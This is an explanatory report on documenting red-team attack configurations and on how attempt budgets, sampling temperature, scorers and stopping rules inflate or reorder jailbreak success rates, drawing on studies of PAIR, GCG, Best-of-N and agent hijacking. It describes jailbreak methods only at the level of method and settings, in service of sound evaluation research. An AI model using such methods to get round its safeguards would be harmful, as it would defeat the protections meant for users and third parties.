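# Recording how a red-team attack was configured, so that its results can be reproduced and compared

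## What is an attack configuration, and what does it mean to record its provenance?

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it do what it should not do. With language models, the tester usually sends prompts meant to elicit something the developer has trained the model to refuse, such as instructions for a crime or a defamatory letter. People can do this by hand, but much of it is now automated. A program takes a list of forbidden requests, turns each into one or more attack prompts, sends them to the model and passes the responses to a second program that marks them as successes or failures. Researchers then report the attack success rate (ASR) as a percentage and use it to argue that one model is safer than another or that one attack works better.

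That percentage depends on more than the attack and the model. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of prompt-security research with its own experiments, treats every result as a measurement with five parts: the model, the attack, any defense around the model, the dataset of requests, and the "judger" that grades responses. Each part is a named method plus its settings, so the same attack run with two different query limits gives two different measurements. An attack configuration is the full set of these choices for one run.

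*PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the web standards body W3C, defines provenance roughly as a record of who and what took part in producing a piece of data. In red teaming, that data may be the published percentage or the verdict on a single response. A useful provenance record connects the two by storing which components, settings, inputs and outputs produced the result.

### From a goal to a percentage

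Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks against three small open-weight models and published most of the settings. One of the attacks, PAIR, uses one language model to repeatedly rewrite a prompt based on another model's answers. It succeeded on 34% of goals against the model Vicuna-7B.

The run begins with a goal, which is one forbidden request. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 goals from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. Earlier researchers had selected these 50 to avoid duplicates and near-duplicates. Runs can differ in the benchmark used, its revision, the goals selected from it and their exact wording.

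An attack configuration also includes a template. In the simplest attacks, this is fixed text with a slot for the goal; DeepInception, another attack in the study, wraps each goal in a science-fiction scenario. In PAIR, the template is the attacker model's instructions for writing and revising prompts. The template's wording, language and any worked examples are all settings.

The attacker model, which does the rewriting, was Vicuna-13B here. The configuration includes its version and sampling settings, along with the settings of the search around it. PAIR ran three separate streams of revision per goal, each with up to three rounds and early stopping, so the attempt budget was nine target responses per goal.

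Many attacks then pass the prompt through a converter chain, an ordered list of transformations such as translation or encoding. PAIR has no converters, and a careful record shows its chain as empty, because a missing entry could equally mean that nobody wrote it down. The study's low-resource-language attack translated each goal into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani with a named software library, and translated the responses back into English. The choice of converters, their order and their versions can all change the text that reaches the target.

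The target is the model under attack together with its instructions, settings and filters. Nguyen and colleagues ran Vicuna-7B in Ollama, a program for running models locally, at temperature 0.8, which controls how random each word choice is. They also list two limits on the pool of candidate words (top-k 40 and top-p 0.9), a repetition penalty, a context length of 2,048 tokens and a random seed of 0. Their third target, Qwen3-8B, ran at temperature 0.6 with a top-k of 20, so their results for different models reflect different settings as well as different models. A defense is also part of the target. Hong and colleagues treat it as a wrapper around the model, and the attack is run against the wrapped model as a single system.

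The target may not return a complete response. A length cap may cut it off, a filter may block it, or the connection may drop and the program may retry. Evaluators have to decide whether to count a blocked or unreadable response as a failed attack or exclude it from the total. Hong and colleagues, for instance, exclude unlabeled responses from the calculation.

The scorer is the rule, classifier, model or person that decides whether a response counts as a success. (Papers also write "judge", "evaluator" or "detector".) In this run the model Qwen3-30B had two jobs. It judged each round while PAIR was searching, and afterwards it graded the outcome under the written instructions of StrongREJECT, a published grading scheme. The grader notes whether the response is a refusal ($r = 1$ if so, 0 if not) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, $s$ and $c$, from 1 to 5. The published scheme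 combines them as

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8},$$

and the study counts a score above 0.5 as a success. Two middling ratings of 3 give exactly 0.5 and fail; a 3 and a 4 give 0.625 and pass. The model, the instructions, the formula and the threshold are therefore all settings. Nguyen and colleagues add that the thesis behind their data leaves the rescaling out of its equation, and that the code for this step still needs checking.

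Aggregation turns the graded responses into one verdict per goal and one number per run. PAIR could draw nine responses, but only the final revision from each of the three streams went on to the last stage. The scorer took the best of these, and 17 of the 50 goals passed, or 34%. The study's figure for the same attack and target is 96% under a scorer that only checks for refusal phrases.

### What the formula counts

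Nguyen and colleagues write the common form of the rate like this:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, t \le K_i : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\big], \qquad K_i \le K.$$

Here $q_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ goals, $y_{it}$ is the target's response on attempt $t$, and $J$ is the scorer, which gives 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The bracket equals 1 if at least one response for that goal passes. $K$ is the maximum number of responses per goal, and $K_i$ is the number drawn for goal $i$, which can be smaller if the attack stops early. The rate is the share of goals for which any of up to $K$ responses passes the scorer.

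An invented example with five goals and three attempts at each shows what this leaves out.

| Goal | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Any success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fail | fail | pass | yes |
| B | fail | fail | fail | no |
| C | pass | pass | fail | yes |
| D | fail | fail | fail | no |
| E | fail | pass | fail | yes |

If an attack achieves three of five goals and succeeds in four of fifteen attempts, its success rate is 60% by goal and 27% by attempt. Both numbers are correct, and authors could call either one an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name suggests a share of attacks, while the usual calculation gives a share of goals.

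Counting only the first attempt at each goal gives another rate, one goal in five, or 20%. If the three columns stood for three different templates, an author might report the best single template, which is the second, at 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use the label "Top-1" for this best-template figure and others use it for the any-success figure. An attack that stops trying a goal after its first success would make only twelve of the fifteen attempts, with three successes, so the share of successful attempts would rise to 25% while the share of goals achieved would stay at 60%. Extra attempts can turn a failed goal into a successful one but never the reverse, so the share of goals achieved means little unless $K$ is also reported.

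### Configuration and trace

The configuration includes everything the testers set before the run. The trace is what the components then sent and received: the prompts, the responses, the scores, the errors and their order. Researchers who study scientific computing make the same distinction between *prospective* provenance, the planned structure of a workflow, and *retrospective* provenance, its actual execution (*LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance*, 2025). W3C similarly separates a plan from the activity that follows it, and notes that keeping the plan makes it possible to check whether the execution followed it.

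For an attack with a fixed template, the configuration nearly determines the prompts, since anyone with the goal list and the template can rebuild them all. But in PAIR, the second prompt depends on the target's first response, which is partly random. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes a logging system for an AI research assistant, explains that an agent can choose its next steps as it goes, so the record has to follow those choices. The same reasoning applies to any attack that adapts. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ask researchers to keep every prompt and response in order, note which stream each belongs to, and save the scores that caused the search to stop, along with failed calls and retries.

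A trace is not enough to explain a result without the attack's configuration. Suppose a log records three attempts at a goal and then stops. The attack may have reached its attempt limit, or a lenient scorer may have counted the third response as a success. The text of the responses doesn't show which happened, or what temperature was used.

Red-teaming software reflects this division to varying degrees. PyRIT is an open-source framework from Microsoft in which testers assemble attacks from interchangeable targets, converters and scorers. According to Microsoft's *memory data types* documentation page, PyRIT stores the class and parameters of each component in one kind of object and the messages in another. Each piece of a message includes the original text, the converted text, the converters applied, a time and an error status. The scanner garak uses a single object, described on its *attempt*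 page, to hold the prompt, all the outputs, the scores and any attack parameters that differ from the defaults. To recover the defaults, a reader also needs to know which version of garak ran.

### Two meanings of "seed"

Red-team records often use "seed" for two unrelated things, a random seed, which is the number that starts a pseudo-random generator, and a seed prompt, which is a starting prompt from a dataset. When *AdversaBench* (2026) reports "45 seeds", it means 45 starting prompts. When *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports an attack under three seeds, it means three runs with different random seeds. PyRIT has object types called SeedPrompt and SeedObjective, and neither holds a random seed. A column headed "seed" in a results file is therefore ambiguous unless the record states which meaning applies.

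One experiment can use several random seeds. The target's sampling may use one and the attack's search another. Hong and colleagues use the seed 42 both for the target models that accept a seed and for the resampling behind their confidence intervals. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) logs the random seeds of its harness, the software that runs the evaluation, separately for every episode. Recording a seed does not guarantee that every call will return the same text. Nguyen and colleagues list a seed of 0 but call their setup non-deterministic, and in a follow-up they got varied answers to an unchanged request.

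### Four uses of a record

The standard terms for checking a result fit red teaming poorly. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" to mean consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and "replicability" to mean consistent results across studies that each gather their own data. The computing society ACM used the two words the other way round until 2020, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. A rerun of PAIR with the original code falls between the two definitions, because it reuses the code but collects new responses, which are the data. It is clearer to ask what someone wants to do with the record.

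Repeating the run requires the full configuration, the code and an unchanged target. The configuration can include many details. For agents that operate a web browser, *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* includes the size of the browser window, and lists timing differences in the screenshots as a remaining source of randomness. Hong and colleagues consider exact replay possible for a model on one's own machine if the hardware and software also stay constant. For a model behind a company's interface, even the best record cannot bring back an earlier version. GCG, for example, is an attack that appends an optimized string to the request. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that its success rate on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5% after the release of a set of jailbreak prompts, probably because of safety patches.

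Rescoring applies a new scorer to saved responses, so the target need not be available. It requires the complete responses, the goals, and the prompts as sent, because some scorers grade a response against a description of the request, and the verdict can depend on which text they receive. Saved verdicts are not enough. The analysis scripts of *AdversaBench*, for example, read stored verdicts without querying the judges again, so a reader can use them to check the arithmetic but not the judgments. Early stopping also limits rescoring. If a lenient scorer ended the search at the second response, a stricter one may reject that response, but there is no third response for it to score.

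*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* shows how differently repeating an attack and rescoring its saved responses can affect the results. It compares lists of the goals an attack succeeded on, using a correlation that equals 1 for identical lists and 0 for unrelated ones. Three runs of the same attack on the same undefended model, with different random seeds, had an average correlation of 0.62. Two gradings of identical saved responses had a correlation of 0.93. In that setup, most of the variation came from the attack's own search, and rescoring alone would have missed it.

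A team that redoes the experiment independently needs a close description of the method more than it needs files. It writes its own code, so it can do without the first team's software versions, but it has to know what counted as success, how the goals were chosen, what access the attacker had, how many attempts each goal got and how the verdicts were combined. Nguyen and colleagues adapted published attacks to the models and computing power they had, and they say their figures are not meant to reproduce the original scores.

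To compare two results directly, their records must match in everything except the thing being compared. Hong and colleagues adopt this rule, though whether a match is sufficient is a harder question. Recording the outcome of each attempt at each goal helps a great deal. With the fifteen verdicts in the table above, a reader can work out a first-attempt rate of 20% and compare it with another paper's first-attempt rate, which the 60% alone would not allow. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the published code. They ran new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs were not detailed enough.

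Not all red teaming produces a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a kind that works as an "existence proof", in which testers look for examples of bad behavior, including kinds nobody had thought of, without trying to count them. One complete transcript, with the date and the target's version and settings, is enough to establish that a failure happened, even if it took a thousand unrecorded tries to find. Reporting a percentage also requires a record of the failed tries. For PAIR against Vicuna, that record would include the 33 goals on which the attack failed and every response Vicuna gave during those attempts.

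## What did earlier reproducibility studies in machine learning find missing from the record?

Most of the gaps in red-team records appeared earlier in other areas of machine learning. In the late 2010s, researchers began to test how much published results depended on details that papers left out. One of the first areas they examined was deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward.

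### Random seeds and implementations

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm, TRPO, ten times on a simulated running task called HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed. They then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a significance test gave p = 0.0016. Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split shows that such a difference can occur but not how often. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), none of the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, had used more than five random seeds.

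They also ran three public implementations of TRPO with matching settings. On HalfCheetah, with the same small network, the average final reward was 1,939 with the original code, 834 with a second version and 205 with a third. The standard errors were between 140 and 317, so the gap between the first and the last is unlikely to be due to chance. *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) points out that nobody in the original study traced which details of the code were responsible. A paper could have named the algorithm and listed all the usual settings but still omitted something that changed the result by a factor of nine.

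The advice has changed little since. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a long introduction to the field, recommends running several random seeds and saving enough metadata to rerun each one. It says that the experiment should be traceable, the variance should be measured, and no conclusion should rest on one hidden seed, though reruns need not match bit for bit.

### Rebuilding results from the paper

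In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) asked whether papers contain enough information to rebuild their results. Between 2012 and 2017, he tried to implement 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. He reproduced 162 of them (63.5%), counting a paper as reproduced if he could confirm at least 75% of its claims.

Raff then compared 26 features of the papers with the outcomes. He was more likely to reproduce papers that specified their hyperparameters (the settings researchers choose before training). Readability had the strongest association with the outcome, but he measured it by how many readings he needed before he had a full implementation, which is close to measuring how hard the reproduction was. Released code had no significant association with the outcome (p = 0.21). Raff never used that code, so this comparison only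 tests whether people who release code also write more complete papers.

Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers and heard back about 26. He reproduced 22 of those 26, but only one of the other 24. The simplest explanation is that the authors had the missing information and left it out of their papers. A reply may also have encouraged him to keep going, or authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to answer. Raff did not log the reason for each failure. From memory, he lists skipped steps, ambiguous notation and "minor" unstated settings that turned out to matter a great deal. He also made every attempt himself, so the success rate partly reflects one person's expertise.

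In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) used the original code where they could find it. They started with 30 highly cited papers, dropped eight that needed unavailable data or hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers that came with code and data, and five of the 15 that came with data alone. The samples are small, and the team completed every experiment for only three papers.

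In five of the papers the team tried to reproduce, the dataset online did not match the one described. Four papers did not explain how the data was divided for training and testing. The team could not reproduce any paper with either problem, but it did reproduce all four of the other papers that gave no random seeds. It was checking whether a rerun led to the same conclusion, so the exact data mattered more than the exact random numbers. This is useful for deciding what to record about a red-team attack, where the list of goals is the equivalent of the dataset.

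### Checklists and released code

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced a reproducibility program in 2019. It had a code policy, a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers, and a compulsory checklist. The checklist covered the exact number of evaluation runs, the range of hyperparameters considered, the method for choosing among them, a clear definition of each measure, and error bars.

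*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to about 74%. But the policy let authors submit a reimplementation instead of the code they had run. A clean reimplementation helps people build on a method, but it may not explain the published number, as the three versions of TRPO show. The checklist answers were also not fully reliable, since reviewers confirmed code for only 71.5% of the submissions whose authors said they had supplied it. Pineau and colleagues concluded that they did not yet have evidence that the program improved the quality of papers.

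*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, has since looked for an effect of checklists. It used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five conferences for seven items, such as open code, software versions and experimental settings. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of empirical papers with open code rose from 13% to 69%. The study compared the yearly rate of improvement before and after each conference adopted a checklist (or, in one case, an optional statement). Improvement was faster afterwards in 15 of 35 comparisons, slightly fewer than expected by chance. Descriptions of hardware were an exception and improved faster at all five conferences. This is a weak test, because progress on an item that most papers already report has to slow down eventually, but it gives no support to the idea that checklists caused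 the improvement.

Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the reproducible share of papers rose from 28% to 64%. They applied the success rates from Gundersen's 22 papers to their own counts of shared code and data, without rerunning any experiments.

Code sharing may have started to fall. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, looked at five conferences, three of which Coakley and colleagues had also studied, and found that the share of papers with accessible code fell at all five in 2025. The overall share they found, between 40% and 50%, is also lower than Coakley's. Part of the reason may be that Coakley and colleagues counted any paper that mentioned a link to code, and some links lead to a page that has said "code coming soon" for more than a year.

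*Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026), a review of clinical prediction studies, found accessible code for only 12.2% of them, and higher rates of sharing did not necessarily come with better-kept repositories. The NeurIPS checklist, as reprinted in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), now asks for the exact command and software environment needed to reproduce a result, but authors may still answer "No" to the question about code. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that such a form "verifies intention, not execution". *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 10,405 submissions in which some authors had given the same answer to every checklist item.

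Newer proposals therefore check the materials themselves. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit in which authors declare what their code should reproduce for each table and figure, and an AI agent tests the code against those declarations. Hicsonmez and colleagues suggest a lighter check, in which authors would submit their raw result files with the evaluation script and a reviewer would recompute the reported numbers. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, this took about five minutes for a short script and up to an hour for a long one. For a red-team result, authors would submit the saved responses and a working scorer. This kind of check catches calculation mistakes but not forged files.

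### One benchmark, three scores

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's public leaderboard for language models noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored far lower on MMLU there than in its own paper. MMLU is a set of four-option questions covering 57 subjects. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the evaluation software. The leaderboard used a harness from the research group EleutherAI, while LLaMA's developers had adapted the code of the benchmark's creators. Hugging Face tested several models with both implementations and with a third from Stanford's HELM project.

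| Implementation | Text around the question | How it determines the model's answer | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Topic line | The likeliest of the letters A–D | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| HELM | Topic line and "Question:" label | The text the model generates, which must be the right letter | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| EleutherAI harness, January 2023 | No topic line; "Question:" and "Choices:" labels | The likeliest of the four full answers, letter and text together | 48.8% | 52.7% |

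Suppose a model's likeliest next word is "Zygote", followed by the correct letter. HELM marks the question wrong. The original code ignores every continuation except the four letters, so it marks the question right. The EleutherAI harness instead scored each complete answer $a$ by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words):

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{t} \log p(a_t \mid \text{prompt}, a_{<t}).$$

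Here $a_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer and $a_{<t}$ is the part before it. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice, so the wording and length of the options can affect the result. Some evaluators divide the score by the number of tokens so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. Whether they do this is another setting to record.

The EleutherAI harness differed from the other two in both its prompt and its answer rule, and the comparison did not vary them separately. The answer rule more likely caused most of the gap, since HELM and the original code also word the prompt slightly differently and still agree on LLaMA-65B to within a tenth of a point. Falcon-40B beat LLaMA-65B only in the EleutherAI harness, so the choice of software also reversed their ranking. A reader could not apply a fixed correction either, because an older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, scored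 higher in that harness (33.3%) than under the original code (26.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing).

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), written by maintainers of the EleutherAI harness, compares two common prompt styles on the ARC Challenge science questions. One lists lettered options for the model to choose from, and the other, called cloze, scores each answer as a continuation of the question. Switching from cloze to lettered options raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1% to 72.4% and lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%, widening the gap between them from about 10 points to more than 46. GPT-NeoX-20B also scored near chance with lettered options, and when the maintainers read its output, they found that it was not following the format.

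Developers often leave evaluation choices such as prompt style out of their reports. Biderman and colleagues worked out which prompt style the makers of Llama and Mistral had probably used for ARC by checking which one gave the published scores. The averaging method also matters, since averaging MMLU over questions instead of subjects can change the result by several points. The problem continued after the leaderboard dispute. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites an outside team that measured 65.22% for Google's Gemini, against the 71.8% Google had reported. It also says many developers' papers describe their prompts in too little detail for anyone to recreate them.

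EleutherAI later changed its harness to match the original MMLU code, so "MMLU, run with the EleutherAI harness" refers to different tests before and after the change. A record therefore needs the software's version as well as its name. Hugging Face published the exact code revisions it ran for the EleutherAI harness and HELM, but for the original code it linked only to a proposed change. Biderman and colleagues recommend releasing the evaluation code, the full prompts and the rules for extracting answers. Their harness can also save the model's output for every question, which allows later checks without rerunning the model.

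### When a weak attack makes a defense look strong

A poorly configured attack nearly always makes its target look more secure than it is, whereas a poorly configured benchmark can make a model look better or worse. Researchers learned this from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong, such as a photograph with a little added noise. Attackers usually find them by following the classifier's gradient, which indicates the small changes that would increase its error most. A defense can appear to work because it makes the gradient useless as a guide without fixing the classifier's errors, or because the attack took too few steps or steps of the wrong size.

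Carlini, Athalye and colleagues responded in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) with guidance and a checklist. They ask evaluators to state what the attacker knows and may change, report all the attack's hyperparameters, and confirm that running the attack longer would not help. They also suggest testing the attack itself. For example, an attack that may alter an image without limit should always succeed, and if it doesn't, it is probably broken.

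A fully documented attack can still be weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around all thirteen published defenses they tested. They chose these defenses as teaching examples, so the result is not a failure rate for the field. The original evaluators had generally tried to tailor attacks to their own defenses but had not gone far enough. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen. A good record lets a later reader spot a search that stopped too early or an attack unsuited to the target, but it can't show that no better attack exists.

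### What is different about red teaming

Much of this applies directly to red-team attacks. A template can matter as much as the wording around an MMLU question, and a scorer is similar to the answer rule. But MMLU has an answer key, and an attack on an image classifier has a true label and a measurable limit on how far the image may change. Most jailbreak goals have nothing comparable, so the scorer, often itself a language model, has to decide whether a free-form response is harmful enough to count.

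PAIR uses a model as the attacker and adapts its prompts to the target's answers, so two targets can receive quite different prompts under one configuration. By contrast, every model tested on MMLU in a given harness gets the same questions in the same words. Running Henderson's random-seed experiment on PAIR would require repeating the entire search for every goal, because drawing new responses to the saved prompts would miss the variation in the prompts.

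The scorer can also influence later prompts when an attacker model receives its verdict after each attempt. A different scorer could have led the model to write different prompts, and the saved record does not contain those prompts or the responses to them. With the original MMLU code, the questions stay the same, so an evaluator can save the model's probabilities and try a different answer rule later.

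## How much do attempts, sampling and stopping rules change a success rate?

A model usually gets one chance at each MMLU question, but an attacker can try the same goal many times, and the extra attempts can greatly raise the success rate.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose every attempt at a goal succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. All $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the chance of at least one success is

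$$P_K = 1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.01$, this is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and about 98% for 392.

The formula applies to a single goal. Benchmarks mix easy and hard goals, so putting their average probability into the formula overestimates the success rate. For example, every attempt in one benchmark might have a 1% chance of success, while in another, half the goals have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half are impossible. Both have a single-attempt success rate of 1%, but with 392 attempts per goal, the first reaches about 98% and the second 50%.

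Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data from Best-of-N jailbreaking, an attack that makes random surface changes to a request until one version works. The data covered 159 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average success rate rose much more slowly, because a few requests had tiny chances of success. For most of the models it roughly followed

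$$-\log \mathrm{ASR}_K \approx aK^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model. Llama 3 8B was an exception: the attack eventually succeeded on every request, so there were no very hard ones left to slow the average down. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law at all. In any case, a rate at one attempt budget isn't enough to work out the rate at another, although Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate success at 1,000 attempts from 100 samples per goal.

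Attempts are also not independent in adaptive attacks such as PAIR. The chance of success may rise as the attacker model finds a better approach, or stay low if it keeps rephrasing a bad one.

Repeating an attempt adds almost nothing if the prompt stays the same and the target always picks its most likely next word, because the responses will be nearly identical. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the number of distinct responses to each goal divided by the number of attempts. In its main experiments, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00.

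If an attack does not adapt and the testers save every attempt, they can calculate the rate at smaller budgets without assuming anything about $p$. For a goal with $k$ successes among $M$ saved attempts, a random selection of $b$ attempts contains at least one success with probability

$$1-\binom{M-k}{b}\bigg/\binom{M}{b}.$$

For the invented table of five goals and three attempts near the start of this report, the average success rate is 27% for one attempt, 47% for two and 60% for three. This calculation requires the results of all three attempts at every goal, so it doesn't work if the attack stopped at its first success on a goal.

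### Generation Exploitation and GCG

In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the target's sampling settings, such as its temperature, without changing the wording of the request. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported a success rate of 0.89, against 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues examined how the two rates were obtained.

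Generation Exploitation sampled eight responses per goal with each of 49 combinations of sampling settings, 392 in total. One classifier picked the most promising response, and another, trained in the same way on different data, decided whether it was a success. GCG spent 500 steps optimizing a suffix for each goal and then drew a single response at one fixed setting. A goal with a 1% chance of success per response would nearly always count as a success under the first procedure but almost never under the second.

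This doesn't show that GCG is the better attack. For a closer match, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of the 500 suffixes GCG produces along the way and counting any success. That would equalize the number of responses but not the work of finding the suffixes.

They also checked whether the sampling settings themselves made the target more vulnerable. They used the same 100 goals and 49 settings, but drew 49 responses per goal at each setting and added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0. On the 13B chat model, the single-response success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate, which counts a goal if any of its 49 responses succeeds, rose with temperature. The single-response rate rose more clearly on the 7B chat model, so sampling settings can change the success rate even for a single response.

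The average success rate and the best-of-49 rate can move separately because a higher temperature made success less likely for many goals but raised others from almost no chance to a small one. For example, if two hypothetical goals have success probabilities of 40% and 0%, their average is 20% and their expected best-of-49 rate is about 50%. If the probabilities change to 38% and 2%, the average is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate rises to about 81%.

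### Repeating the unmodified request

When an attack gets many attempts, much of its success may come from repetition. To test this, Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, which gave each attack about 50 attempts per goal but the unmodified requests only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the unmodified requests had a reported success rate of 0.31. When Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 responses to each of the same 160 requests at temperature 2.0, the rate was 0.83. The best of the 17 attacks scored 0.88, and most of the others scored below 0.6.

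The experiment shows that repetition alone is a strong baseline, but not that the best attack adds only five points, because the 0.83 and the 0.88 come from different scorers. Chouldechova and colleagues expect the two scorers to agree on most responses, but they could not check this because they did not have the original scorer. Some of the 160 requests are also harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, and a model that answers them raises the success rate without doing anything wrong.

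Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. They sent each of their 50 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times without changing the wording. None had succeeded with a single response, but with 100 responses each, half did, according to the scorer based on StrongREJECT (the study's other two scorers gave 80% and 100%). The figure was about 42% based on an informal reading of the responses.

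More attempts also raise the chance that a scoring mistake is counted as a success. If a scorer has a 1% chance of wrongly marking each failed response as successful, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success is 39.5% for a goal with 50 failed responses and 63% for one with 100. A scorer that looks accurate on single responses can therefore make a best-of-100 success rate unreliable.

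Nguyen and colleagues recommend running the unmodified request with a single attempt as a baseline, and also with as many attempts as the attack gets. An attack with five attempts per goal should have to beat five repetitions of the unmodified request. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest Best-of-N jailbreaking as a tougher test.

Repeating an attack also affects the success rate measured for AI agents. The US standards agency NIST reported on experiments with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that an agent will read. Repeating the attacks raised average success from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. NIST concluded that testing over several attempts may give more realistic results.

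### Rankings that change with the budget

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, compared 11 attacks under the same limits on target responses. They included TAP, in which an attacker model grows and prunes a tree of candidate prompts, and Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the text. Against Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had a higher success rate than Best-of-N with five responses per goal (60.5% against 43.5%) but a lower one with 100 (91.5% against 96.0%). When Feng and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, Best-of-N trailed another attack on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. If a paper reports only one budget, the choice of budget can therefore determine which attack appears stronger. Reporting the success rate at every budget up to the maximum avoids this, and requires no extra calls if the testers saved each verdict.

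Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna-7B by changing how the attacks used their attempts. One was DeepInception, and the other was a method they call rewriting, in which the target rephrases the request over several rounds.

| Attack | Original setup | Success | Revised setup | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 1 response | 32% | 5 responses to the same prompt | 66% |
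| Rewriting | 5 streams of up to 5 rounds | 64% | 1 stream of up to 5 rounds | 16% |

Rewriting went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind. Both revised setups allow at most five responses per goal, but rewriting now also has one starting point instead of five. Each rewrite builds on the last, so a single stream explores fewer kinds of prompt. The experiment cannot show how much of the drop came from this and how much from the smaller number of responses.

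By a rough calculation, the number of streams could explain most of the drop. If each stream had an independent 16% chance on every goal, at least one of five streams would succeed on about 58% of goals, close to the 64% in the original setup. For DeepInception, the same calculation gives about 85% for five attempts, well above the 66% observed. That gap is consistent with some goals being much harder than others. Each figure comes from one run on 50 goals, so neither comparison is precise.

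### Streams, stopping and failed calls

A budget of nine responses could mean nine unrelated prompts, one prompt revised eight times, or three prompts each revised twice. Recent studies also set very different limits for PAIR: nine target responses for Nguyen and colleagues, ten for Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) in *Risk Under Pressure*, 20 iterations for Menon and Cheng (2026) in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, and 100 for He and colleagues. Readers therefore can't tell much from the attack's name about how many attempts it was allowed.

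Stopping early saves calls without changing the share of goals achieved if any success counts and the same scorer both stops the search and decides the final result. It can change that share if a different scorer decides the final result, or if the attack submits only one selected response. GCG, for example, usually keeps the suffix with the lowest loss, a measure of how unlikely the target is to begin with a compliant phrase. Menon and Cheng note that this suffix may not produce a successful response, so the attack can fail even if another suffix from the same search would have worked.

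When streams run in parallel, some responses may arrive after the first success. Testers have to decide whether to keep them, score them and count their cost.

Menon and Cheng propose a success rate that takes the number of calls into account. A failed goal scores 0, and a successful one scores

$$1 - 0.2\left(\frac{K_i}{N}\right)^2,$$

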